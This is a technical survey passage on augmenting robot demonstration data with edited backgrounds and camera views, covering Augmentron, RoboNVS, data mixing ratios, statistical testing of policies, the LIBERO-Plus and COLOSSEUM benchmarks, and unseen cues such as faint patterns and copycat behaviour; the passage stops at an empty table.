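In simulation, Liang and colleagues first tested how much additional camera views help when the robot uses only the original camera. Across four tasks, adding views from 20 degrees to either side raised average success from 12.5% to 58.0%. When they kept the total number of videos the same, success still rose to 33.5%. Views from 60 degrees helped much less. The gains were larger when table textures varied, and single-camera policies responded more strongly to the background, which suggests that additional views reduce reliance on some spurious cues.

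Most existing recordings don't include views from other camera positions, so RoboNVS generates them. It uses estimated depth to work out where each visible surface would appear from the new position, and a video generator fills in the areas the original camera couldn't see. On three real tasks, policies trained with generated views succeeded in 55–70% of trials, compared with 5–25% for policies trained on the original view alone.

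### Rendering one scene through the recorded cameras

Augmentron, the system from Tandon and colleagues, generates a new background once and then calculates how it would look from each camera at each moment. It has five steps:

1. The software combines the recorded joint angles with a three-dimensional model of the robot to work out which pixels show the arm. A language model turns the task description into prompts for a segmentation model, SAM 3, which finds the task objects and the table.
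2. For each fixed camera, the software takes up to 96 frames and removes the pixels that show the arm or the task objects. It then takes the median of the remaining values at each pixel. Since the arm moves, most of the table is visible in at least some frames, so the result is a picture of the empty scene.
3. An image generator edits this picture according to a prompt. It also produces a simple room made of six images: four walls, a floor and a ceiling.
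4. The software renders the new surface or room from every camera's recorded position.
5. It pastes the original pixels of the arm and task objects on top, and keeps the recorded actions.

A fixed camera needs only one rendering of the background for the whole recording. The wrist camera needs a new one for every frame. In standard camera geometry, a point X on the table appears at the pixel

uₜ ∼ K Rₜ (X − cₜ)

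where cₜ is the camera's position at time t, Rₜ its orientation, and K describes the lens. The sign ∼ means that the first two coordinates of the result have to be divided by the third, which is the point's distance in front of the camera. The joint readings determine cₜ and Rₜ.

Suppose the wrist camera looks straight down from 40 cm and has a focal length of 600 pixels. If the camera moves 5 cm to the right, a vein in the marble has to move 600 × 5/40 = 75 pixels to the left in the image. A generator that draws each frame separately would have to reproduce this shift by chance. Augmentron calculates the shift, so the vein stays at the same point on the table in every frame and every camera.

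This method keeps the background consistent over time and across camera views. It also preserves the geometry of the arm and objects by keeping their original pixels, if the masks are accurate. It needs calibrated cameras and a model of the robot, and it doesn't reproduce all physical effects. For example, pasting an arm onto a steel surface doesn't add the arm's reflection.

Augmentron can change the table's surface without changing the room, or the reverse. If the mug robot's owner has confirmed that only the table is irrelevant, the software can change just the table's surface.

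#### The matched comparison

Tandon and colleagues recorded 1,793 demonstrations (just over nine hours) of a robot placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. They compared two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on these recordings and the other on a set in which edited copies replaced half of them. Both versions had the same amount of data and number of training steps. The team ran 50 trials per task for each version in each of three conditions.

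With the edited copies, success rose from 66.7% to 76.7% in the original scene, from 18.0% to 45.3% with distractors on the table, and from 50.7% to 67.3% when a steel surface replaced the wood. All three tasks improved with distractors, even though the edits changed surfaces and surroundings rather than adding distractors. Most of the gain on steel came from towel folding, where success rose from 54% to 94%. But in the original scene, success with the cup fell from 86% to 72%.

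Tandon and colleagues trained only one policy for each task and data mixture. The 150 trials behind each percentage measure how reliably those policies perform, but retraining on the same data could produce better or worse ones. For a sense of scale, when Jiang and colleagues retrained one of their simulated policies on newly rendered images, average success over seven tasks rose by 5.7 points, and success on one task rose by 32.5 points. The large improvement with distractors in all three of Augmentron's tasks is hard to attribute to luck alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

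#### RoboEngine and masked noise

In a separate comparison, Tandon and colleagues trained policies for longer on all the real recordings plus edited copies. One policy used copies from Augmentron and another used backgrounds from RoboEngine. A third used masked noise, the crude background edits mentioned earlier (random static, 16-pixel blocks, a strong blur, plain black or distorted colours).

| Copies used in training | Original scene | Distractors | Steel surface |
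|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentron | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| RoboEngine | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Masked noise | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

Augmentron's policy had one and a half times as much training data as the other two, because it used two edited copies of every demonstration instead of one. All three policies trained for the same number of steps, but its training images were more varied. Part of its lead could come from this variety rather than from consistency.

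Augmentron's advantage over masked noise also depends heavily on the vase task. With distractors, Augmentron's policy succeeded in 44% of vase trials and the masked-noise policy in 6%. This difference accounts for nearly 13 points of the 14-point gap in average success across the three tasks. In the original scene, masked noise did better on both of the other tasks.

With masked noise, the software uses one type of distortion throughout a recording but redraws the random details for each frame and camera, so the static in the wrist camera's image is unrelated to the static in the fixed camera's image. Despite this inconsistency, a policy trained on such images did at least as well on some tasks as one trained on Augmentron's consistent scenes.

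#### Processing time

Augmentron's speed advantage is clearer. Tandon and colleagues processed 30 minutes of recordings from four cameras on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Augmentron took 0.47 hours and RoboEngine took 8.14. Cosmos-Transfer1 took 10.31 hours for just one camera, and based on that, Tandon and colleagues estimate it would take almost 24 hours for all four. Augmentron is faster mainly because it reuses each generated scene for a whole recording.

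### Whether consistency matters for control

Inconsistent edits can affect a policy only if it receives the conflicting images together. Some policies choose each action from the current camera images alone, so a table whose appearance flickers between frames has the same effect as many different tables. Dong and colleagues rely on this when they join separately generated clips, since each frame serves as an independent training example. Policies that use several recent frames could be affected by flicker, although it did not harm RT-1 in the ROSIE experiments. Disagreement between cameras can affect even single-frame policies, because a policy normally receives all the cameras' images at once.

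Jiang and colleagues used a simulator to test whether this disagreement between cameras matters, because there they could vary it and keep everything else the same. Comparing a generator that generates the cameras' images together with one that generates them separately wouldn't settle the question, since the two may also differ in how realistic or varied their images are.

#### Matching what each camera sees

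Their method, state replay, restores the simulator to each recorded moment instead of rerunning the actions. The software changes the scene's appearance, renders one camera's image, restores the scene and repeats these steps for the next camera, so each camera can show the same movement with a different appearance.

Suppose the table can be wood or marble, each with probability one half. The cameras can share one choice or make separate ones:

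| Fixed camera | Wrist camera | Shared choice | Separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Wood | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Wood | Marble | 0 | 1/4 |
| Marble | Wood | 0 | 1/4 |
| Marble | Marble | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In both cases, each camera shows wood half the time and marble half the time, so the per-camera probabilities (the marginals) are the same. A policy that used only one camera would therefore receive the same distribution of images either way. Any systematic difference in success must come from how the images are paired.

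Pairing removes the contradictions that separate choices create, but it also reduces the number of combinations from four to two, and the lost variety could have helped the policy. The experiment measures the net effect, which is what someone choosing an editing method needs to know. However, a result of zero doesn't show that contradictions are harmless, because the benefit of variety could offset their harm.

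Jiang and colleagues started with 16 LIBERO tasks and kept seven in which a policy without augmentation succeeded 40–90% of the time in an initial test, so that success rates could rise or fall. In total, they trained 896 policies, most of them diffusion policies with a separate image network for each camera. For most conditions, they did five to seven training runs per task. In the main tests, the two camera views were always consistent with each other.

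| What the cameras disagreed about in training | Loss of success, in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces and lighting | −0.64 | −3.43 to 2.09 |
| Whether an extra object was present | 0.00 | −2.53 to 2.55 |
| The target object's colour | −1.85 | −4.63 to 0.69 |
| The target object's position | 3.30 | 0.64 to 6.28 |

A negative number means policies trained on disagreeing images did slightly better. For the three appearance changes, the average loss was close to zero, and the upper ends of the intervals were all below 3 points.

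The result for extra objects is weaker evidence than it looks, because an extra object visible to one camera would also have been visible to the other only about 12–13% of the time. The table was visible to both cameras in almost every frame, and the target object in about 90% of them.

#### Contradictory positions

To test geometry, the software drew the target object 10 cm from its true position in both cameras' images, using two perpendicular directions for each task. Both cameras showed the object shifted in the same direction in the consistent condition and in different directions in the contradictory condition, where the object's positions in the two images were about 14 cm apart. Each camera used each direction half the time in both conditions, so each camera's marginal distribution again matched across conditions.

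Contradictory positions reduced success by 3.3 points compared with consistent ones. The reduction appeared in six of the seven tasks, and the researchers had specified the comparison before they trained these policies. But the 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 6.94 points, so the true effect could be very small.

This includes only the harm from disagreement between two wrong images, not the harm from showing the object in the wrong place to begin with. In another condition, shifting the object only in the wrist images during training reduced success by 5.5 points compared with correct geometry. That average depended strongly on one task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket.

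The effect was much larger when policies were trained on correct geometry and the object was shifted only during testing. A 10 cm shift in the wrist image reduced success by 33.3 points (90% interval 23.8 to 41.5). Success on the soup and sauce task fell from 82.1% to 2.1%, while success at moving a bowl from a stove to a plate was unaffected. Blacking out the wrist camera reduced success by 56.2 points.

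The 33.3 points measure how much the policies relied on the wrist camera to locate the object, not how much harm inconsistent training images do. A real wrist camera wouldn't normally show an object 10 cm from its true position. Still, the result suggests that drifting outlines are risky, because training images that show the object in slightly wrong places corrupt the information these policies depend on most.

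#### How far the results apply

Jiang and colleagues recommend protecting the geometry of task objects and exploring looser requirements for backgrounds and lighting. For the mug robot, the two cameras could then show different marble as long as both showed the mug in the right place. Simpler software that edits each camera's images separately, with the mug masked, might be good enough.

These results don't show that geometry always matters more than appearance. A 10 cm shift and a change of colour have no common scale, so a smaller shift might not have reduced success at all, and a more extreme change of appearance might have reduced it more. The averages also obscure differences between tasks. In the soup and sauce task, disagreement about the target's colour reduced success by an estimated 8.0 points, though the interval runs from slightly below zero to 16.3.

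The type of policy may matter too. The diffusion policies process each camera's image separately and combine the results only before choosing an action, which may limit how closely they can compare the images. Jiang and colleagues also tested ACT, a policy that combines information from the cameras earlier. The average loss from colour mismatches between cameras was 2.19 points for ACT and −1.85 points for the diffusion policies. This difference became uncertain when they left out any one of four tasks. They did not test a pretrained VLA or a real robot, and their small images contain less detail for a policy to compare.

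The study also didn't vary shadows or contact. The best evidence on shadows comes from the green-screen experiments, where the software replaced the cloth and any shadows on it. Policies trained on random textures still did well on real robots, so shadows on the background can't have been essential for those tasks. A robot that judges the height of a mug by its shadow might need those shadows. Contact is more likely to matter, because a gap of a few millimetres between the fingers and the mug can determine when the gripper should close.

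## Fine-tuning on the edited data and testing the result

Suppose the mug robot has 50 demonstrations on the wooden table, and software has made copies of them on marble, steel and other surfaces. Someone still has to decide how many copies of each demonstration to use, whether to keep the originals, and what fraction of each training batch (the examples the network processes before each update) should be edited copies. Few experiments have tested these choices, and most of those experiments changed several things at once.

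### Copies, originals and batches

If training keeps the originals and samples all recordings equally, k edited copies per demonstration make up k/(k + 1) of each batch. One copy gives 50%, four give 80% and nine give 90%. Software can also set the share directly. If there are nine copies per demonstration and each batch is half originals and half copies, it samples each original nine times as often as each copy.

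With more edited copies, the policy trains on more surfaces, but if the number of training steps is fixed, it trains less on each image. The originals are useful because they contain no editing errors. A policy trained only on copies could learn to depend on an artefact, such as a faint rim around the mug, that never appears in a real camera image.

Yuan and colleagues tested how the number of copies and the use of originals affected towel folding, using backgrounds generated by RoboEngine. They made eight attempts in each of three new scenes and scored each attempt from 0 to 6 for the grasp and the fold.

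| Training data | Passes through the data | Recordings processed in total | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 originals | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.6 |
| 50 copies | 1,000 | 50,000 | 3.6 |
| 50 originals and 50 copies | 700 | 70,000 | 4.0 |
| 100 copies | 700 | 70,000 | 4.2 |
| 200 copies | 400 | 80,000 | 4.2 |
| 300 copies | 300 | 90,000 | 4.4 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that more copies help, with diminishing gains, and that mixing in the originals is better than using 50 copies alone but no better than using 100 copies. Although they made fewer passes over larger datasets to keep the number of training steps similar, the policy with 300 copies still processed 80% more recordings during training than the one with 50, which could explain some of the rise from 3.6 to 4.4. The experiment also covered only one task, with 24 attempts per policy, and did not test the policies in the original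 scene, where leaving out the originals would be most likely to hurt.

Tandon and colleagues compared two recipes for Augmentron's edited data. The 50/50 recipe, used in the matched comparison described earlier, replaced half of the demonstrations with edited copies. The 33/67 recipe kept every original and added two edited copies of each, which tripled the amount of data.

| Recipe | Training steps | Original scene | Distractors | Steel surface |
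|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 30,000 | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| 33/67 | 30,000 | 68.0% | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| 33/67 | 45,000 | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |

At 30,000 steps, the recipe with more edited data did better with distractors but worse in the original scene and on steel. This could mean that a larger edited share improves robustness to clutter but hurts performance elsewhere. However, the amount of data changed along with the share. The 33/67 policies at 30,000 steps also came from partway through a longer run. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was still about three times its final value, while the 50/50 policies had finished their schedule. Completing the longer run raised success with distractors by 15 points, almost three times the difference between the recipes at 30,000 steps.

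In RoboART's follow-up experiment, Majumdar and colleagues filled each batch with 80% old data and 20% new data. With about 300 new trajectories and more than 3,000 old ones, this meant sampling each new trajectory at least two and a half times as often as an old one. They also lowered the learning rate. The policy succeeded more often in both ordinary and altered conditions, so it didn't lose its earlier skill. But the new data were real recordings, and the team tested no other ratio, so the result doesn't show that 20% is a good share for edited images, which may contain errors.

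Training on a much larger share of altered data can also leave performance in the original scene intact. Jiang and colleagues used four altered copies and one original of each demonstration, so 80% of the training data was altered. In the original scenes, their policies succeeded 87.2% of the time with the copies and 86.6% without them. However, the copies came from a simulator and had none of the errors an image generator makes.

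These experiments do not establish a best ratio. Keeping the originals is a sensible default because it requires no new recording and no result clearly shows that it does harm. To find out how many copies to use, a team would have to vary only that number, holding the edited share, the number of training steps and the learning-rate schedule constant.

### Testing what should change and what should not

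A low error on the edited copies shows only that the policy has learned the actions the software attached to them. Whether those actions were right, and whether the policy now ignores the table in general, requires running the robot. Four kinds of test cover the main possibilities:

| Test for the mug robot | Desired result | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The original wooden table | Success stays at least as high | Fine-tuning damaged an existing skill |
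| Real tables of materials that no copy showed | Success rises | The policy learned particular surfaces instead of ignoring the surface |
| New lighting, clutter or camera position | Success doesn't fall | The policy depends on something else in the scene |
| The mug in a new place, or a request for the bowl | The movement changes accordingly | The policy ignores something relevant |

Researchers have to set aside the new tables for testing before the software makes any edited copies. Jiang and colleagues, for example, kept 3 of their 16 table textures and 3 of their 12 object colours for testing. Tests on a physical robot should use real tables, because edited test images could contain the same artefacts as the training images.

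Tests of features that the software didn't vary can reveal a wrong diagnosis, and also any wider benefit, such as Augmentron's gain with distractors.

Some tests should combine changes. *LIBERO-Plus* tested pairs of six kinds of change, with 2,000 trials per condition. One VLA consistently did worse than it would have if the changes had reduced success independently. Xie and colleagues found that most of their pairs did little additional harm, so it isn't safe to assume either pattern for a new policy.

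#### Over-invariance

A policy is over-invariant if it ignores a feature that should affect its actions. In the extreme case, an arm that makes the same movement whatever the camera shows is invariant to the table. If the mug always stands in the same place, this arm could pass the tests on the original table, on new tables and under new lighting, but it would fail once the mug was moved.

*LIBERO-Plus* shows how over-invariance can look like robustness. When the researchers reworded the instructions, ten policies lost 25.3 points of success on average, less than with any other change except new backgrounds. Policies may tolerate rewording partly because they ignore the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the most robust policies, did about as well on one set of tasks when the instruction was blank. When the researchers then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce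 instead of alphabet soup, success fell to nearly zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

The results for object positions were similar. Several policies' performance dropped only a little when extra objects appeared on the table, but much more when the target moved. They may have memorised where the target usually stood. The standard demonstrations probably let them succeed without using the instruction or attending closely to the target. A mistaken invariance in the editing wasn't the cause, because these policies had not trained on edited copies. However, a user who wrongly calls a feature irrelevant could produce the same behaviour, and the same tests would detect it.

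If the owner wants the blue mug, testers can put a blue and a red mug on the table and swap their sides between trials. A policy that ignores colour will bring the blue one about half the time. Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test with red and blue cubes. For each failed trial, testers should record whether the robot stalled or brought the red mug. They should also run the test before fine-tuning, because if the robot brought the red mug just as often then, the edited copies didn't cause the mistake.

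A good score can also come from a part of the system other than the one under test. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a separate planner interprets the instruction first, so differences in wording never reach the network that chooses the movements. *LIBERO-Plus* found that three policies that coped well with new lighting still succeeded in 43–67% of trials with the main camera blacked out. Their wrist cameras supplied much of what they needed, so they could have coped with new lighting even if their processing of the main camera's images was sensitive to light.

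### How many trials the tests need

If the robot succeeds in a share p of n trials, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Near 50% success, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points for 20 trials, 14 for 50 and 8 for 150. A robot that brings the mug in 10 of 20 trials could therefore have a true success rate from about 28% to 72%. The approximation fails near 0% and 100%. It gives a margin of zero after 20 successes in 20 trials, although an exact calculation shows that the true rate could be as low as 83%.

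The margin for the difference between two policies with the same number of trials each is about 1.4 times as large, or 31, 20 and 11 points. Augmentron's two recipes, with 150 trials each, differed by 5 to 9 points in each of the three conditions at 30,000 steps, so all three differences could be due to chance.

Testing both policies from the same starting positions can make a comparison more precise. Suppose an old and a new policy each attempt the same 50 starts. Both succeed on 25, both fail on 13, only the new policy succeeds on 10, and only the old one succeeds on 2. The new policy's success rate is 70% and the old one's is 54%. If these rates came from separate trials, the margin of error on the 16-point difference would be about 19 points, too large to conclude that the policies differ. Shared starts allow a comparison based on the 12 starts where only one policy succeeded. If the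 policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus. With new camera positions, one version of its method succeeded on 71 tasks where its baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded on 9 where that version failed. For another version, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of a difference. Tandon and colleagues reset the objects by hand and did not match the starting positions across policies, so their results can't be compared this way.

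However, more trials only measure a particular trained policy more precisely. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a second run on the same data can produce a noticeably better or worse policy. If σ is the standard deviation of the true success rate across training runs, and R policies each get n trials, the variance of the average success rate is approximately

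σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rn)

Suppose the standard deviation of success rates across training runs, σ, is 8 points and success is near 50%. With 150 trials of one policy, the 95% margin is about 18 points, compared with 8 if we count only the variation between trials. Even unlimited trials would only reduce it to 16. Training three policies and testing each 50 times gives a margin of about 12 points with the same amount of robot time.

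The true σ is usually unknown, because many robot studies train only one policy per condition. When Jiang and colleagues retrained policies on newly rendered data, one task's success rate rose by 32.5 points, while the other six changed by between −7.5 and +5.0 points. Some of this variation is noise from the trials, but 32.5 points is larger than most reported gains from augmentation.

### The invariance ratio

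Robot trials are slow, so it is tempting to check for invariance inside the network instead, with the ratio that Jiang and colleagues used in their study of recoloured objects. They call it the invariance ratio. If φ(s, z) is the list of the network's internal features for physical state s (the positions of the arm and the objects) with appearance z, the ratio is

mean ‖φ(s, z) − φ(s, z′)‖ / mean ‖φ(s, z) − φ(s′, z)‖

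The ratio divides how much the features shift when only the appearance changes by how much they shift when only the state changes. If changing the table from wood to marble shifts the features by 2 on average, and moving to another moment of the task shifts them by 10, the ratio is 0.2. Jiang and colleagues calculated it from four moments of one demonstration per task, with three altered appearances of each moment.

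A low ratio doesn't prove that the policy acts correctly. The ratio can fall because its denominator, the distance between states, grows. If training doubles that distance to 20, the ratio drops to 0.1 even though the policy's features are as sensitive to marble as before. The denominator may also be large because the features follow the arm closely, even if they barely reflect the mug's position. And because the ratio averages over many features, it can stay low even when the later layers turn a small change in the features into a different movement.

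The ratio also doesn't indicate which features matter. For a robot that must bring the blue mug, a ratio near zero for the mug's colour would be a warning. The ratio is most useful for deciding what to test on the robot. Fine-tuning should lower it for the table's surface, but if it also falls sharply for a relevant feature, that feature needs a test.

### COLOSSEUM and LIBERO-Plus

Two simulated benchmarks standardise many of these changes. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) applies 14 changes to 20 tasks. It varies the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles and of the object that receives it. It also varies the light's colour, the table's colour and texture, the walls, the camera position, the distractors, friction and mass. Policies train on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task, then attempt each task 25 times under each change.

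Changing one factor typically reduced the tested policies' success rates by 30–50% in relative terms, and changing all the factors together reduced them by at least 75%. One policy, PerAct, succeeded 34.5% of the time in unaltered scenes and 6.4% with everything changed. Training on demonstrations that varied all the factors raised the 6.4% to 27.5%, recovering most of the loss. These policies predate π0 and π0.5, so current VLAs may not show drops of the same size.

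Pumacay and colleagues also reproduced four tasks on a real robot. Across all factors, the simulated results explained about 61% of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.614). The match was close for table colour (R² = 0.94) but only moderate for table texture (R² around 0.5). A simulated test of new surfaces would therefore be a useful first check for the mug robot, but it couldn't replace trials on real tables.

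LIBERO-Plus changes the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the arrangement of objects. These seven factors are divided into 21 more specific changes, such as the direction of the light or the distance of the camera. *DIVA* (2026) lists how many of the 10,030 tasks belong to each factor, and each policy attempts every task once. Lighting and backgrounds together make up only 22% of the tasks, so they have a limited effect on the overall score.

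Overall scores have risen quickly. In the original 2025 results, the best policy trained only on unaltered demonstrations reached 69.6%. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1%, *ZimaBlue* (2026) 86.7% and *ΔWAM* (2026) 87.8%. Small differences between such reports mean little. *ΔWAM*'s comparison implies a score of 85.7% for π0.5, while *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* gives it 84.6%. That 1.1-point gap is larger than *ZimaBlue*'s 0.9-point lead over its closest competitor.

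The overall score can also hide opposite weaknesses, as the results in *Leap-VLA* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026) show when set beside those of OpenVLA-OFT:

| Policy | Overall | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2% | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 55.6% |
| ABot-M0, tested in *RoboSeed* | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 94.1% |

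OpenVLA-OFT and Leap-VLA have almost the same overall score, but edited copies with new surfaces and lighting could help Leap-VLA far more. The other two policies already handle changes in background and lighting almost perfectly in this simulator. New arrangements of objects pose a different kind of difficulty. *StellaVLA*, which gives the policy a demonstration as context, improved on its baseline by 23.5 points with new camera positions but by only 0.1 points with new arrangements, where the movement in the demonstration no longer fits the scene.

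Some teams also train on altered LIBERO-Plus scenes before testing on the benchmark. This raised ZimaBlue's success rate with new camera positions from 58.1% to 95.4%, and its overall score by 5.3 points. In the original study, similar training raised the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. After such training, the benchmark tests new values of features that the training data already varied, so it no longer shows how the policy would handle a kind of change it has never encountered.

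## Cues that people cannot see or name

Suppose the mug robot has trained on copies that vary the table's surface. It can now fetch the mug from real tables that weren't in the copies, so it passes the test for the diagnosed feature. But it still stalls in a relative's kitchen, and the owner can't find another difference that explains why. Moving the clutter, changing the light and covering the wall don't help.

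The remaining cause may be a pattern too faint to see, a visible pattern with no ordinary name, or a combination of features that are harmless separately. It may also lie outside the image, in the joint readings or in the robot's past actions, which the policy may copy. Or it may be a physical property that cameras don't record, such as the mug's weight. The evidence is good for past actions, indirect for faint patterns, and very thin for weight.

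### Patterns too faint to see

The best evidence on faint patterns comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "ship". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

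E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

Many features meet the first condition and fail the second. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid them, because it only rewards correct predictions.

To test whether a network can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues changed the pixels of each training image very slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. In the stricter version, they gave all images from the same original class the same wrong label, so anything visible in the training images pointed to the wrong answer in the test.

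A new network trained on this set still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing gives 10%. A network trained with randomly chosen labels reached 63.3%, and normal training gives 95.3%. The faint patterns therefore carry information about the class, and a network can learn them even when visible features mislead it.

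The experiment tested only image classifiers. Robot policies may well learn similar patterns, such as the faint noise of one laboratory's camera, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. Nor would a policy's failure after an invisible change prove it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some tiny changes fool a classifier through a blind spot of that particular network, without using any predictive pattern in the data.

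Besides missing features that are faint, people may be unable to grasp patterns spread across a whole image, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests. Magnifying the image wouldn't help with such patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes faint patterns that are entangled with visible features from dataset artefacts that are independent of those features. Augmentation that changes a visible feature may also disturb a pattern entangled with it, but would leave an independent artefact in every copy.

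### Visible patterns and combinations

Pooled robot data contain visible differences that few people could name. Xing and colleagues ran the first image of each episode in 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment through two pretrained vision models. When they plotted the results, the parts formed separate clusters with very little overlap. The overall look of an image can therefore reveal which part of the collection it came from, even if no single object or colour does, and knowing the part narrows down the possible tasks.

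Policies trained on the collection behave as if they used this information. In a simulated scene, Xing and colleagues told three of them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently picked up a can of cola instead, a task that appears only in another part. Presumably the scene looked more like the recordings with the can. Xing and colleagues could name the cue in their smaller experiments because they had planted it. They acknowledge that they can't identify which correlations these large policies rely on.

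Asking the demonstrator won't always help. Dai and colleagues note that people find some parts of a task hard to put into words, including visual cues they use subconsciously.

A combination of features can be hard to identify even if each feature has a name. Suppose the policy fails whenever the mug and the table have similar colours, as GenAug's policies tended to. For a white mug on white marble, DFA's search could return either the mug's colour or the table's, since changing either one would prevent the failure. If the owner then approves copies with mugs of every colour on white marble, the robot may still fail with a blue mug on a blue counter. The policy depends on the contrast between the two colours, which a list of each object's properties doesn't include.

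### Past actions and joint readings

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies policies that repeat their own previous action. Its example is a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action predicts every moment of the recording correctly except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. If that policy controlled the car, the car would never leave the light. A policy can learn to repeat its previous action even without receiving that action as an input, because the action can often be inferred from two successive observations.

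Wen and colleagues trained policies to imitate experts on six simulated control tasks, with the two latest observations as input. They measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the policies were more predictable than the experts. For a simulated hopping robot, the prediction error was eight times smaller for the policy than for the expert. More predictable policies tended to earn less reward, though six tasks are few for a correlation. Some policies for a simulated running robot never started to move.

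A low error on recordings that training didn't use can't rule this out. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, in which one model also received the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unused recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
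| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted the driver better and drove much worse.

If someone suspects copying, training can suppress it. In Wen and colleagues' method, an encoder turns the observations into features eₜ, and a second network tries to recover the previous action aₜ₋₁ from them. The encoder learns to make this hard. Removing all trace of aₜ₋₁ would be a mistake, because successive actions are usually similar and the policy would lose what it needs to choose the current one. The second network therefore also receives the current action aₜ, and the encoder maximises

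H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

This is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the features eₜ and the current action are known, so information that the two actions share can stay in eₜ. Wen and colleagues report significant improvements on a variety of tasks, but the method works only if someone has already identified the previous action as the cue.

Joint readings could cause a similar problem for the mug robot. If the person always reached along similar paths, the arm's position partway through a reach largely predicts the rest of the movement. Edited copies make the table a worse predictor but leave the joint readings and actions unchanged, so editing images could increase the policy's dependence on the joint readings. This risk is plausible but still needs to be measured. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) lists joint readings among the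 features that may reveal the task to a policy, but its experiments concern visual cues.

### Properties that leave no visual trace

Suppose the owner uses opaque travel mugs, half of them full and half empty. A demonstrator feels the weight and grips full mugs with 15 newtons and empty ones with 5. If the images and joint readings look the same in both cases, a network that minimises squared error learns to grip every mug with 10 newtons, which may be too little for a full one. Editing the images cannot correct this because they don't show which mugs are full.

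The problem is worse if the full mugs usually stood beside the coffee machine, because the policy could then use the machine as a stand-in for weight. A search would correctly find that the machine affects the grip, but the owner would probably call it irrelevant because it has nothing to do with how to hold a mug. Training on copies without the machine would remove the policy's only clue to the weight, and the grip would drift back towards 10 newtons. The robot needs a force sensor here, or it needs to lift the mug slightly before settling on a grip.

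There is little direct evidence on cues that people cannot see or name. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the person's actions and the robot's observations. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), research on causal confusion has implicitly assumed that these confounders are either directly observable or embedded in the observations. The dashboard example fits that assumption because the camera records both the hazard and the indicator light, but the weight of a closed mug does not, because images don't show it. RoboART predicts failures from images, so it has the same limitation. *THE COLOSSEUM* varies mass and friction, so researchers can at least use a simulator to test whether a policy is sensitive to them.

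### What a search over a fixed list can return

In DFA, Peng and colleagues search only among edits to a list of properties, so the search can never find a property that isn't on it. If no listed edit works, the user at least learns that the cause lies elsewhere, but an edit that does work can be more misleading.

Suppose a policy reaches for the mug only if

2c + w ≥ 1

where c is 1 if the image contains the factory camera's faint noise pattern, w is 1 if the table is wooden, and both are otherwise 0. With the factory camera the sum is at least 2, and the robot works on any table. With the home camera and a steel counter it is 0, and the robot stalls. The search turns the steel into wood, the sum rises to 1, and the robot reaches for the mug. The search reports the table, although the camera's pattern has twice the weight.

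The report is true but incomplete. A wooden table would have prevented this failure, but the copies all come from the home camera, so the policy can't learn from them to ignore the difference between cameras. One extra run, with a steel surface in a scene where the robot normally works, would expose the problem. If the robot still works, the steel can't be the whole explanation.

An edit may also change more than the listed property, as ReShoot's redrawn videos did. If an image generator that turns a steel counter into wood also removes faint camera noise, the search may attribute a failure to the steel when the noise caused it. Laying a real wooden board on the counter is a good check because it changes the surface without changing the camera.

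Ilyas and colleagues conclude more generally that while a model relies on features people can't perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A list of named properties is meaningful to people, but its faithfulness still has to be tested. In practice, faithfulness is a matter of degree. A policy may depend on both the table and a faint pattern, and reducing its dependence on the table still helps.

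### Responses that need no name

Several methods reduce dependence on a cue without anyone naming it, though each needs something else instead.

| Response | What people have to supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
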